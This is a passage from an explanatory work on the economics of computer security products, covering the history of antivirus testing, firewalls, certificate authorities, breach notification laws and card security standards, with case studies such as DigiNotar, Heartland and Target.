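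McAfee denied that he or other vendors had hyped the threat to sell software. He said he had never contacted a reporter or sent out a press release, and that the coverage had cost him money. His scanner was shareware, which people could copy freely and were trusted to pay for. Only about 10 per cent of shareware users paid, so many of the callers who tied up his staff had probably paid nothing. But companies paid between $3,250 and $20,000 for a licence, and McAfee's sales agent for the mid-Atlantic states told Quittner that customers could not get through on the phone. In October 1992 the company went public and raised $42 million.

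The fact that reporters approached McAfee also doesn't answer a charge of exaggeration. But a product manager at Central Point Software, a competitor, gave the same figure of five million, and a data-recovery consultant admitted that he had called the press partly to attract business. Other vendors tried to calm people. Peter Tippett, who ran the antivirus firm Certus, said that users were more likely to spill coffee on their keyboards than to catch the virus. In Britain, Alan Solomon, whose company sold a well-known scanner, also thought the press had greatly overstated the danger.

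The scare sold products because people expected harm. Most buyers paid before 6 March and never encountered the virus. The scare also lost the industry some trust. Virus Bulletin's *The Real Virus Problem* (1993) reported that the public had been wary of vendors' figures ever since, and called this understandable.

Some antivirus protection was partly for show. The Michelangelo virus hid only in the boot sector, which a scanner can check in a second or two. Symantec's free removal tool also scanned all of the user's program files, and Cluley suspects this was because nobody would have trusted such a quick scan.

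### Testing scanners against the WildList

Buyers had few independent evaluations of antivirus software to rely on. In February 1992 the National Computer Security Association, a for-profit body, rated McAfee's scanner 100 per cent effective and five others between 44 and 88 per cent. Quittner found that McAfee had paid for all six ratings and chosen the competitors, leaving out his two biggest. The ratings came from a second test. David Stang, the association's founder, said that McAfee had disliked the first one, and had found and supplied the viruses used in the second. McAfee insisted that nobody could have rigged the scores, but he was still paying for the evaluation of his own product, which is the arrangement Anderson warned about.

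The collection mattered because vendors competed over how many viruses they could detect, and most viruses hardly existed outside laboratories. Smith wrote that ordinary users had any chance of encountering only a handful of the roughly 1,000 viruses known in 1992. The WildList, which began in 1993, was meant to identify that handful. Volunteers, most of them at antivirus companies, reported the viruses they had found on real users' machines. A virus was added to the main list once two volunteers had reported it independently, and testers used confirmed samples to check products.

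The magazine Virus Bulletin gave its VB100 award only to products that detected every virus on the WildList. Two other certifiers, ICSA Labs and Checkmark, also used the list (Landesman, 2007, *The wild WildList*).

By 2007 the threat had changed. Marx and Dessmann (2007), in *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*, pointed out that the WildList covered only software that spreads by itself, such as worms. That left out Trojan horses, which pose as something harmless and rely on people to install them, and spyware, which secretly collects information. Criminals had moved to these because they could make money from stolen bank passwords but not from worms. Panda Software found that Trojans made up 83 per cent of new malicious programs in the first half of 2007, and worms 8 per cent. The list also missed targeted attacks, which rarely hit enough victims to draw the two independent reports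 needed for a listing.

The WildList was also slow. Marx and Dessmann's laboratory, AV-Test, was receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month, while the WildList had added an average of 13. Only 11 of its 84 listed reporters sent anything in May 2007. Each list came out about 40 days after the month it covered, and many testers then waited three more months so that vendors could catch up. Marx and Dessmann also speculated that companies might avoid reporting viruses their own products missed. The list's owner sold certifications, so it had a reason to keep the test easy. AV-Test sold a different kind of test and had its own interest in the argument, but the numbers on reporters and delays come from the list's published issues.

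Virus Bulletin replied that critics had misunderstood the award. Hawes (2008), in *A commitment to quality and reliability*, wrote that the VB100 measured a vendor's competence and reliability, and did not rank products or show that they caught everything. Vendors shared samples, so nothing on the list should have been new to them. A single pass or fail meant little, and buyers should look for a steady record over several years. Landesman added that criminals were selling fake scanners, which reported nonexistent infections and charged for removing them. A shared test helped ordinary people tell these from real products.

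This is a good defence of a minimum standard, which would have kept many worthless products out of the market. But it did not help buyers choose among the products that passed, and some treated it as more than a minimum. Greenberg remembers the VB100 as a ranking that "virtually guaranteed a product's commercial success". Seltzer (2008), in *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem*, thought that a failure could exclude a vendor from some contracts, even if the product had missed only a Windows 95 virus that could not run on any of the customer's systems. Vendors had to spend effort on such old viruses, and the test gave them no credit for catching new ones.

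### What happened on 50 laptops

Laboratory tests leave out the user. *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) used the design of a medical trial to include them. The researchers sold 50 people in Montreal identical Windows laptops with Trend Micro's antivirus software, and refunded the price to those who stayed to the end. Participants used the laptops as they liked for four months and brought them in once a month so the researchers could search for anything the software had missed.

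The software detected 95 separate threats, nearly all of them Trojans, on 19 of the 50 laptops. The researchers inferred that almost half of new computers would become infected within four months without protection. This overstates the result, because 19 of 50 is 38 per cent and some of the files might never have run. The study also had no comparison group without antivirus software.

The monthly searches found 18 threats on ten laptops that the software had missed. Nine were adware, which shows unwanted advertising, and seven were other unwanted programs. Only two looked like malicious software, and one of these was a fake antivirus scanner that demanded payment. The product caught 84 per cent of the known threats if all 18 count as failures, or 98 per cent if only the two malicious programs do. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers could count only threats that their tools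 detected or the participants noticed.

Perhaps surprisingly, participants with more computer expertise were more likely to encounter a threat. *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) again linked attacks to expertise, as well as to heavy network use and peer-to-peer file sharing.

A much larger survey points to a smaller benefit. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues report that the security company SurfRight scanned more than 100,000 computers in late 2009 and found infections on 32 per cent of those with up-to-date antivirus software and 46 per cent of those without protection. People often run a second scanner because they already suspect an infection, so both rates are probably higher than among computers in general. Together, the two studies suggest that antivirus software stopped a good deal of malicious software but fell well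 short of the perfect scores vendors advertised.

### How a few firms came to own the market

Gary Hendrix founded Symantec in 1982 to write artificial intelligence applications, and the company had almost no antivirus business until it bought Peter Norton Computing for $70 million in 1990. By 1992 the Norton group brought in 75 per cent of Symantec's revenue, according to Channel Insider's *Security Vendor Symantec 25 Facts You Should Know*. Symantec then bought competitors, including Certus for $5 million in November 1992 and Central Point for $60 million in 1994, according to Zeltser's list of its purchases. In 1998 it bought the antivirus businesses of IBM and Intel for less than $37 million in total. McAfee's company, by then called Network Associates, bought Solomon's the same year.

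Zeltser estimates that Symantec and McAfee together held between 60 and 85 per cent of the market from 1993 onwards. In the early years, expert buyers chose products for their technology. By 2005 most customers could not evaluate a scanner and relied on the brand. A newcomer also needed a large support staff and agreements with shops and computer makers. The leaders could therefore leave invention to start-ups and buy the ones that succeeded. They could also charge more, and Symantec had been raising its average prices by about 25 per cent.

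Microsoft was harder for antivirus specialists to buy or outspend than their other rivals. It first bundled a scanner, supplied by Central Point, with MS-DOS 6.0 in 1993, but failed to displace the specialists. The scanner had no built-in way to fetch new virus signatures, so it soon fell behind unless users found and installed updates themselves. Ten years later, with many customers permanently online, Microsoft bought the Romanian antivirus firm GeCad and two other security companies.

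Zeltser expected Microsoft to charge for antivirus software, partly to avoid antitrust trouble. At first it did, with a subscription called OneCare, which was widely ridiculed for failing a VB100 test in 2007. In 2009 Microsoft replaced OneCare with a free download, Security Essentials. Starting with Windows 8 in 2012, it built antivirus protection called Defender into the operating system, where it runs unless the user installs another product. This gave a scanner to home users who would never have paid for one, and also protected other people whom their infected machines might have attacked.

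Intel bought McAfee for $7.7 billion in 2011, hoping to build security into its chips, and gave up majority control in 2017. McAfee sold its business division, now part of Trellix, to a private equity firm in 2021. In 2022, a group of investors led by Advent bought the consumer business, which keeps the McAfee name. Symantec split the same way in 2019, when the chip and software company Broadcom bought its business products and the Symantec name. The consumer half kept Norton, bought Avira and Avast (which already owned AVG), and is now called Gen Digital.

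Zeltser predicted that other software would absorb separate security products, leaving them only a few niches. This largely came true for basic virus scanning on home computers. The surviving consumer brands now bundle scanning with identity protection and private browsing, while businesses went on to buy a new generation of products that monitor how programs behave.

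## Firewalls and website certificates

When companies connected their offices to the internet in the 1990s, anyone in the world could try to reach their computers. When companies sold goods online, customers could not easily tell a real shop from a copy. Firewalls keep strangers out of a company's network, and certificates let a browser check that it has reached the right website. A firewall protects the company that buys it, whereas a certificate mainly protects visitors to the buyer's site.

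### What the Morris worm led to

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between Unix computers over the internet. It infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 connected computers within a day, according to Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris worm is?* (2024).

Twelve days later, an official at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the head of a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University agreed to start a response team, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). DARPA (1988) announced it in December as the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT. Its job was to put research sites in touch with experts during an attack and to collect reports of security flaws.

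Commercial firewalls appeared more than two years after the worm, which was only one reason for them. *Network Firewalls*, by Ingham and Forrest, dates the first firewalls to about 1987, before the worm. These were routers, devices that pass data between networks, and they stopped one department's faults from spreading to the rest. Ingham and Forrest think the internet's growth would soon have ended its early culture of trust even without the worm. Eugene Spafford, who analysed the worm at the time, wrote in CERIAS's *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023) that the boom in add-on security was due to later malicious programs, from Code Red and Nimda to ransomware.

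The first firewall sale owed more to an eager salesman than to any attack. Marcus Ranum worked in a sales support office at the computer maker DEC, where he built a copy of the company's internet gateway. Ranum and Avolio recall in *FWTK history* that a salesman then sold "a firewall like decuac", meaning Ranum's machine, to a very large customer, so Ranum had to build another and write a manual for it. Avolio's *Firewalls and Internet Security, the Second Hundred (Internet) Years* dates the delivery to 13 June 1991 and describes the customer as a large chemical company.

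### How a firewall filters traffic

Data crosses the internet in packets, small blocks that carry the addresses of the sending and receiving computers. Each packet also carries port numbers, which show what service it is for, such as 80 for web pages or 25 for email. A simple firewall checks every packet against a list of rules. A company's rules might allow packets from outside to reach port 80 on its web server and block everything else coming in.

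A firewall must still let in replies from the websites staff visit. Early filters kept no record of previous packets, so they admitted any packet marked as part of an existing connection. Attackers could put that mark on their own packets. Later firewalls record each connection that someone inside the network opens and admit replies only until that connection closes.

Some firewalls also examine content. A proxy, such as the one Ranum wrote for file transfers, receives the outside connection itself, reads the commands in it and passes on only what the rules allow. Newer products identify which application the traffic belongs to, because many applications now share the ports that web pages use.

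A firewall cannot filter traffic that goes around it, for example through a modem on an employee's desk. Securing every machine behind the firewall was expensive, and having a firewall gave companies a reason to neglect those machines. Ingham and Forrest quote a description of such networks as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center".

### From specialists to equipment makers

DEC soon had competitors. Trusted Information Systems, the consulting firm that had taken over IBM's secure version of Xenix, released a free firewall toolkit in October 1993 and later sold a commercial version. Secure Computing's Sidewinder firewall reused technology from LOCK, a military system intended to exceed the Orange Book's A1 class, according to Cryptosmith's *LOCK*. In 1994 the Israeli company Check Point released FireWall-1, which let administrators set rules with icons and a mouse instead of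 editing text files. These products were known as firewalls by that December, when NIST (1994) published a guide to them.

Network equipment makers entered the firewall market early. Cisco (1995), the leading maker of routers, announced in October 1995 that it was buying the small company that made the PIX firewall. Its customers could then get routers and firewalls from the same supplier. Juniper, another equipment maker, bought the firewall company NetScreen in 2004.

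The specialists kept a large part of the market. Check Point (2002), citing the research firm IDC, put its own share of firewall software at 65 per cent in 2001, up from 61 per cent a year earlier. That figure probably excludes the ready-made boxes that Cisco and others sold. Nir Zuk, who had helped build Check Point's firewall, moved to NetScreen and then founded Palo Alto Networks, whose firewalls recognised applications. Check Point's president later told Fortune (2014) that every vendor had such a product and that it had become a commodity. Cisco, Check Point and Palo Alto Networks all still sell firewalls, so the equipment makers took over only part of the market.

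### Errors in 37 company firewalls

A company can buy a good firewall and write bad rules for it. Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, examined the rules on 37 Check Point firewalls, collected in 2000 and 2001 from banks, telephone companies, carmakers and others. He looked for 12 mistakes that broke well-established guidelines. Nine of the 12 appeared in more than half of the firewalls, and only one firewall had fewer than two mistakes. Almost 80 per cent had a rule that let any kind of service in from outside, and a similar proportion let people manage the firewall over insecure connections.

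More complex firewalls had more errors. Wool measured a firewall's complexity, RC, by adding up its rules, the named machines and groups those rules referred to, and the possible paths between the networks the firewall joined. A firewall with *i* network connections has *i*(*i* − 1)/2 paths. The number of errors was roughly ln(RC) + 1.5. This formula gives between eight and nine errors out of 12 for the average firewall, which had a complexity of 1,121, and about five for the simplest, which had a complexity of 30.

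Safer default settings helped in one sample of firewalls. Those running Check Point's newer versions averaged 7.2 errors, against 9.6 for the older ones, even though customers who upgraded kept their old rules. *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) found no such improvement between versions in a later sample.

The companies in the first study had all paid for an outside audit, perhaps because they suspected problems, so the sample can't show how common bad rules were among all firewalls. Wool had also co-founded a company that sells software for finding these errors. Still, the study shows that companies could own a firewall for years without knowing that it let almost anything through.

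### How a browser checks a website

A firewall cannot tell an online customer whether a shop is genuine. Browsers use certificates for this. A certificate links a website's name to a public key, a long number with a matching private key that only the site should have. Anyone can use the public key to check a digital signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. The process has five steps:

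1. The site's owner creates the two keys and sends the public one, with the site's name, to a company called a certificate authority.
2. The authority checks that the applicant controls that name, for example by asking for a particular code to appear on the site. It then signs a certificate containing the name and the public key.
3. When a visitor connects, the site sends the certificate to the browser.
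4. The browser checks the name, the expiry date and the authority's signature. The signature must lead back to an authority on a list that comes with the browser or operating system.
5. The site uses its private key to sign some fresh data, which proves that the certificate belongs to it. The two sides then encrypt everything they exchange.

A thief who copies a bank's certificate fails at the last step, which requires the bank's private key. But the thief can pass every check by persuading or tricking an authority into signing a new certificate with the bank's name and the thief's own key. Any authority on the browser's list can vouch for any site, because browsers normally have no record of which authority a site uses.

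The system is therefore only as safe as its most careless authority. Suppose a browser trusts 100 authorities, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. A bank that pays extra for the strictest authority faces the same risk as everyone else, because a thief can seek a false certificate for the bank's site from any of the others.

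### Why authorities had little reason to be strict

Certificates went on sale in the mid-1990s, when Netscape built encryption into its browser and VeriSign, a certificate authority, began signing certificates for websites. Site owners paid for them and wanted something quick and cheap that every browser would accept. Visitors, who would suffer if an authority issued a certificate to an impostor, neither chose the authority nor paid it. Checking applicants more carefully would have raised an authority's costs and annoyed more customers, without giving site owners a benefit they could see. In a comment on a 2017 Google proposal, one site owner complained that the big American authorities charged a fortune for a few address lookups and some arithmetic.

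Merchants likewise pay the assessors who check their card security, and in the 2000s many websites paid for privacy seals to display to visitors. Browsers did not check these seals. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) used them to measure how reliable paid endorsements were. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged up to $7,999 a year and relied largely on information the sites supplied about themselves. Edelman compared the seals with independent data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software entered a different email address in each web form and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

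| Sites, January 2006 | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

By Bayes' rule, a seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal appeared on about 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites and 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones. This was because sites with something to hide had more reason to buy a seal and TRUSTe did little to keep them out, not because the seal made sites worse. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything as a result.

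TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something first. Even if both claims were true, the remaining members could still be worse than average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules did not restrict. The study is therefore a poor test of whether TRUSTe enforced its rules, though it fairly tests whether members met the standard that visitors probably thought the seal represented. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, checked whether complicated sites simply had more ways to fail, and the difference remained when he compared only sites with forms or downloads.

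BBBOnLine, a Better Business Bureaus scheme that examined applicants more closely, did better, but the difference is based on just three bad sites and is not statistically significant. The scheme's checks were slow, it had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed its privacy seal to new applicants.

### The DigiNotar break-in

DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority that notaries founded in 1998. It also issued certificates for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs its 2011 breach. An intruder got into its public web servers on 17 June, reached the certificate-signing machines on 1 July, and produced the first false certificate on 10 July.

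DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, when staff repaired a broken routine test and it showed certificates that were missing from the company's records. The company cancelled the false certificates it could find and hired a security firm. By the end of the month it believed the problem was over, but it had missed a certificate that covered every address ending in google.com.

On 28 August a user in Iran posted on a Google help forum that the Chrome browser had blocked Gmail. Someone had been redirecting Iranian users to false Google sites that could read their email and collect their passwords. Other browsers accepted the false sites' certificate, but Chrome rejected it because Google had built in a list of the keys that Google sites were allowed to use. Without this exception to the normal checks, the attack might have lasted much longer.

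Many browsers check with the authority whether a certificate is still valid, and the investigators used these requests to estimate the number of victims. The requests came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. The estimate is rough because several users can share an address and some older browsers did not send such requests.

The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not tell whether there were more, because DigiNotar had kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had altered them. SC Magazine's *DigiNotar breach fallout widens as more details emerge* reports that the most important servers also had weak passwords and no antivirus software. Since nobody could separate the good certificates from the bad, browser makers had to reject them all. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on 3 September, and a court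 declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

DigiNotar's bankruptcy was a severe penalty, but it came after the harm. Google had not asked DigiNotar for a certificate, and the Gmail users in Iran had probably never heard of the company. Neither Google nor the users could have protected themselves by choosing a better authority.

### Public logs of certificates

Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system for making every certificate public. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a copy to several logs run by different organisations. Each log returns a signed receipt, and the authority includes the receipts with the certificate. A browser that enforces the system rejects any certificate without them. An authority, or an intruder inside one, therefore cannot make a working certificate for google.com without leaving a public record that Google can find.

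Log operators could be dishonest, so the design makes tampering visible. Each log regularly publishes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from all its entries so far. If an operator removes or changes an old entry, the new fingerprint will not be consistent with the earlier ones, and anyone who kept those can prove the tampering.

Chrome began requiring log entries in January 2015, at first only for "extended validation" certificates, an expensive kind for which authorities also checked the organisation's identity. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) describes how Google found a log entry that September for a google.com certificate it had never requested. The certificate came from Thawte, a Symantec brand. Symantec, an antivirus company, had moved into certificates in 2010 by buying VeriSign's certificate business, which already included several of the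 earliest authorities.

After an investigation, Symantec reported that its staff had issued 23 test certificates without the site owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015) writes in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google then found several more in the logs with "a few minutes of work". Symantec's second audit found another 164 certificates for 76 domain names, and 2,458 for domain names that nobody had registered.

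Symantec maintained that the certificates had never left its test machines and had put nobody at risk, and Google had no evidence of harm. But Symantec could not accurately count the certificates it had wrongly issued, which mattered because an authority sells only its assurance of who holds which key. Google required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016, and Chrome extended the rule to all authorities in 2018.

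### Removing Symantec

In January 2017 a post on a public mailing list pointed out more suspicious Symantec certificates. Symantec first put the number at 127, but by March Google was reporting at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates through its systems without proper supervision, and had known for some time that their security was poor.

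Browser makers had rejected DigiNotar within days, but Symantec was much larger. It had issued more than 30 per cent of all certificates valid in January 2015, and its certificates accounted for 42 per cent of the certificate checks Firefox recorded. Rejecting them all at once would have broken a large part of the web and taught people to click through security warnings. Google also noted that when only one browser rejects an authority, users tend to blame the browser.

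Google therefore proposed to shorten the life of Symantec's certificates in stages. Site owners objected to replacing certificates that had nothing wrong with them. According to Böck's *Symantec sells certificate business to DigiCert* (2017), the final plan was considerably milder. Chrome would reject Symantec's oldest certificates from April 2018 and nearly all the rest from October 2018, 21 months after the mailing-list post (Google, *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates*, 2017). Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, instead of rebuilding its systems.

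Browser makers were able to discipline certificate authorities when customers were not, because a certificate is useless if browsers reject it. Browser makers do not depend on authorities for income, and their own users suffer when an authority fails. But the Symantec case showed that a large authority could expect more than a year's notice before browsers stopped trusting its certificates, while a small one could be out of business in three weeks.

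### Free certificates and what the logs miss

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others helped set up, began offering free certificates to the public in December 2015. Software on the website's server proves control of the site's name, then obtains and renews the certificate automatically. Sponsors and donors cover the costs, so Let's Encrypt earns nothing extra by approving a doubtful applicant. It also removed most of the reason to pay for a basic certificate, and many small sites that had never used encryption could now do so.

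A free certificate shows only that the applicant controls a domain name. A fraudster who registers a name that looks like a bank's can get a valid certificate for it, and the browser will report a secure connection to the fraudster's site. The logs will contain the certificate, but nothing in the entry will be false. The logs also cannot reveal the theft of a site's private key, because the thief can use the existing certificate. Nor do they show how carefully an authority checked an applicant, and careless checking was the main problem with Symantec's partners.

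Even when an entry is plainly wrong, someone has to notice it. Google discovered that Symantec had issued false certificates, and Opera, the browser maker, learned the following week that some were for opera.com, according to Opera's *Misissued certificates*. More recently, Cloudflare, a large internet company with a team working on certificates, also missed false ones. Between February 2024 and August 2025 a Croatian authority, Fina, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public lookup service. They were in the logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only when outsiders reported them in September 2025. Microsoft's software trusted Fina, although Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not.

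Let's Encrypt is now the largest authority by number of certificates, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Google include free certificates with their hosting. DigiCert, Sectigo and GlobalSign still sell certificates, mostly to large organisations that want support and help managing thousands of them. Browser makers continue to stop trusting some authorities. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, one of the older firms, and Entrust sold its certificate business to Sectigo the following year.

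Authorities and browser makers have also agreed to make certificates expire sooner, so a false or stolen one is useful for less time. The maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in March 2029. Few organisations can replace certificates that often by hand, so the paid authorities increasingly sell software that automates the work.

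## Card security rules, breach notices and cyber insurance

A certificate helps protect a customer's card number on its way to an online shop. Its safety then depends on the shop and the companies that process the payment. In the 2000s, such companies lost millions of card numbers and other personal records. Much of the harm fell on customers and the banks that had issued the cards, so the companies had too little reason to prevent it. State laws, card contracts and insurance policies each moved some of the cost back to the companies. All three also created compliance demand, where companies buy a product because a rule, contract or auditor requires it.

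### Breach notices

Before 2003, an American company that lost its customers' records could usually keep quiet about it. A California law that took effect on 1 July 2003 ended this for data about Californians, and Appelman pointed out that it also applied to businesses outside the state. The California Civil Code's *Section 1798.82* (2011) requires a company to tell residents when an unauthorised person has probably acquired their unencrypted personal information, which most such laws define as a name together with something like a driving licence or card number. A company did not have to notify anyone if the stolen files were encrypted, which gave companies a reason to buy encryption.

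In 2005 ChoicePoint, which collected and sold personal data, notified about 163,000 people of a breach. Eight more states had breach notice laws in force by the end of that year, and another 19 followed in 2006. All 50 states now have one, according to *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work* (Kesari, 2022).

A breached company had to pay for letters, call centres and often a year of credit monitoring for its customers. Schneier (2009), in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, argued that these expenses reduced the externality by making companies face the true cost of a breach. But large companies could afford the expense. ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees and later found a buyer. The owner of the TJ Maxx shops put the cost of losing more than 47 million customer records at $178 million, and a year later its quarterly profit was up 47 per cent.

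Breach notice laws made only some harms public. They did not require notice from a manufacturer that lost the designs for a new engine, because the thief had taken nobody's personal information, or from a company whose files an intruder had destroyed without copying. Since December 2023 the US securities regulator has required listed companies to report any cyber incident that would matter to investors, but most companies are not listed.

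A company also cannot report a breach it has not noticed. Senator Rockefeller said at a 2014 hearing that federal agents had told more than 3,000 companies the previous year that they had been hacked (Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015)).

### Measuring the effect on identity theft

Counting breaches cannot show whether the notice laws worked, because the laws themselves cause companies to report more breaches. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft*, therefore counted identity theft. They used the complaints that people in each state made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, from 2002 to 2009. Dividing these into half-years gave 16 periods for each of 50 states, or 800 observations. They then estimated an equation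 of this form:

log(complaints) = state effect + period effect + *b* × law + other factors + error

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Arizona's high rate of identity theft and North Dakota's low one. The period effect accounts for national changes. "Law" is 1 once a state's notice law is in force and 0 before. So *b* measures how complaints changed in states that adopted a law, compared with states that had none at the time. The other factors include income, unemployment and complaints about other kinds of fraud.

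Breach notice laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 per cent on average. An earlier draft by Romanosky and colleagues put the reduction at 5.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8. When the draft used the number of complaints per 100,000 people instead of its logarithm, the effect fell to about 4 per cent and was only marginally significant. Schneier reports that a still earlier version, with data up to 2007, found a 2 per cent reduction.

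The published abstract describes the 6.1 per cent as a fall in breach-related identity theft, but the complaints covered identity theft of every kind, including theft from stolen wallets. The study attributes at most 35 per cent of the thefts with a known source to breaches. If that share applied to all thefts, a 6.1 per cent fall in the total would require breach-related theft to fall by about 17 per cent. That is a large effect for a letter that many people ignored; fewer than 10 per cent of the people ChoicePoint notified, for example, accepted free credit monitoring. Better security at companies may explain some of the fall, but the data cannot separate the effect of companies' precautions from that of their customers' precautions.

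Kesari later compared each state that adopted a breach notification law with a weighted average of other states where reported identity theft had followed a similar trend until then. Requiring companies to notify customers had only a small effect on reported identity theft. Laws that also made companies notify a state regulator reduced it by about 10 per cent, while laws that required notices even for low-risk breaches increased it by 4 per cent.

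### The card networks' rules

Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks could tell companies directly what to do. In December 2004 they combined their separate security programmes into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI standard. Five networks founded a council in 2006 to maintain it (Cheney 2010, *Heartland Payment Systems*). The standard had 12 main requirements and more than 200 detailed ones, including firewalls, antivirus software, activity logs and regular scans for flaws.

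The card networks enforced these rules through contracts that required the banks handling card payments to hold their merchants to the standard. A merchant that refused risked fines or losing the ability to take cards, so even a shop that saw no need for a firewall had to buy one. When cloud security products appeared later, compliance was one of their early selling points too.

Large merchants and payment processors had to hire an outside assessor every year, while small merchants could assess themselves with a questionnaire. The council approved the assessors, but each company chose and paid its own. An assessor could also sell the client products to fix the problems it found, as long as it mentioned that other suppliers existed. Gartner analyst Avivah Litan said that assessor quality was her clients' biggest complaint and that many assessments were very easy to pass (Kaplan, in *Change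 of heart*).

The council began checking samples of assessors' reports in late 2008 and soon put at least four firms on probation. In 2016 the FTC ordered nine assessment companies, including Verizon and PricewaterhouseCoopers, to explain how they worked (FTC, 2016). It asked whether clients helped draft the reports or decide what an assessment covered, according to Ropes & Gray's *FTC launches study of assessment process for payment card industry data security* (2016).

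Customers could not put much pressure on the processors. Forrester's *Beyond the Heartland Incident* observed that shoppers had no say in which processor a shop used, and that shops chose the cheapest compliant one. Processors therefore had reason to do only the minimum needed to comply.

### Heartland and Target

Two of the largest card thefts of the period happened at companies that had recently passed their assessments.

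| | Heartland | Target |
|---|---|---|
| First break-in | Late December 2007 | 12 November 2013 |
| Passed assessment | 30 April 2008 | September 2013 |
| Card theft began | Mid-May 2008 | Late November 2013 |
| Warning from outside | Visa, October 2008 | Justice Department, 12 December 2013 |
| Public announcement | 20 January 2009 | 19 December 2013 |
| Cards affected | 88 to 100 million | About 40 million |

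Heartland processed card payments for about 250,000 merchants. The intruders got in through a form on a payroll website, whose eight-year-old code let them send commands to the database. Staff noticed within two days but did not remove all of the malicious software. The intruders then spent almost six months finding a way into the separate network that handled card payments, where they recorded card numbers in transit.

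Heartland's assessor, Trustwave, passed the company while the intruders were looking for that route. Trustwave's automated scans had left out the payroll website because the two networks were supposed to be separate, although at least three connections joined them. The card rules made the client responsible for deciding what to scan. According to an internal Trustwave email that emerged in a later lawsuit, Heartland had described the December attack as a flaw it had discovered, without saying that anyone had used it.

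The standard also did not require companies to encrypt card numbers moving through their own networks, where the thieves took them, as Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, told the Senate (*Statement of Robert Carr*, 2009). Carr told Kaplan that audits "give you a false sense of security". The breach cost Heartland more than $148 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine (*Trustwave Sued by Insurers Following Heartland Breach*). That presumably includes the settlement of up to $60 million for card-issuing banks (Visa, *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement*).

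At Target, a large American retailer, the intruders used a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor that sent its bills through Target's network. They moved from there to the tills and installed software that copied each card as a customer swiped it. Target's security tools detected them several times. Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which relies largely on press reports, gives this sequence:

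- Around 28 November, Symantec's antivirus software flagged suspicious behaviour on a server.
- On 30 November, a monitoring product from the security company FireEye raised urgent alerts about the same server, where the intruders were installing software to send the card data out.
- On 2 and 3 December, FireEye's product raised more alerts as the intruders updated that software and began removing the data.

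Target had not allowed the FireEye product to delete malware automatically, and its staff did not act on the alerts. At least one alert gave only the generic name "malware.binary". Target's finance chief told the Senate that staff had seen and evaluated some of the intruders' activity (Mulligan (2014), in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*). Each day, Target's systems logged more than a billion events, automatic tools narrowed these to a few hundred for staff to review, and staff opened dozens of cases. Target had bought products that worked, but it had not made sure that someone would recognise the important warning among the others.

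### The card industry's reply

Visa denied that these breaches discredited the standard. In a 2009 speech, its chief risk officer, Ellen Richey, blamed Heartland's "lack of ongoing vigilance in maintaining compliance" (quoted by the blogger Dissent, 2009, in *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland*). Visa's investigators had reportedly found eight violations. In 2014 Richey told the Senate that Visa had never seen a company breached while fully compliant.

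Rich Mogull, a security consultant, complained to Kaplan that investigators "always find something wrong" after a breach. With more than 200 requirements to check, they would probably find something wrong at most companies. Verizon, which both assessed merchants and investigated breaches, reported in 2015 that fewer than three in ten companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing an assessment.

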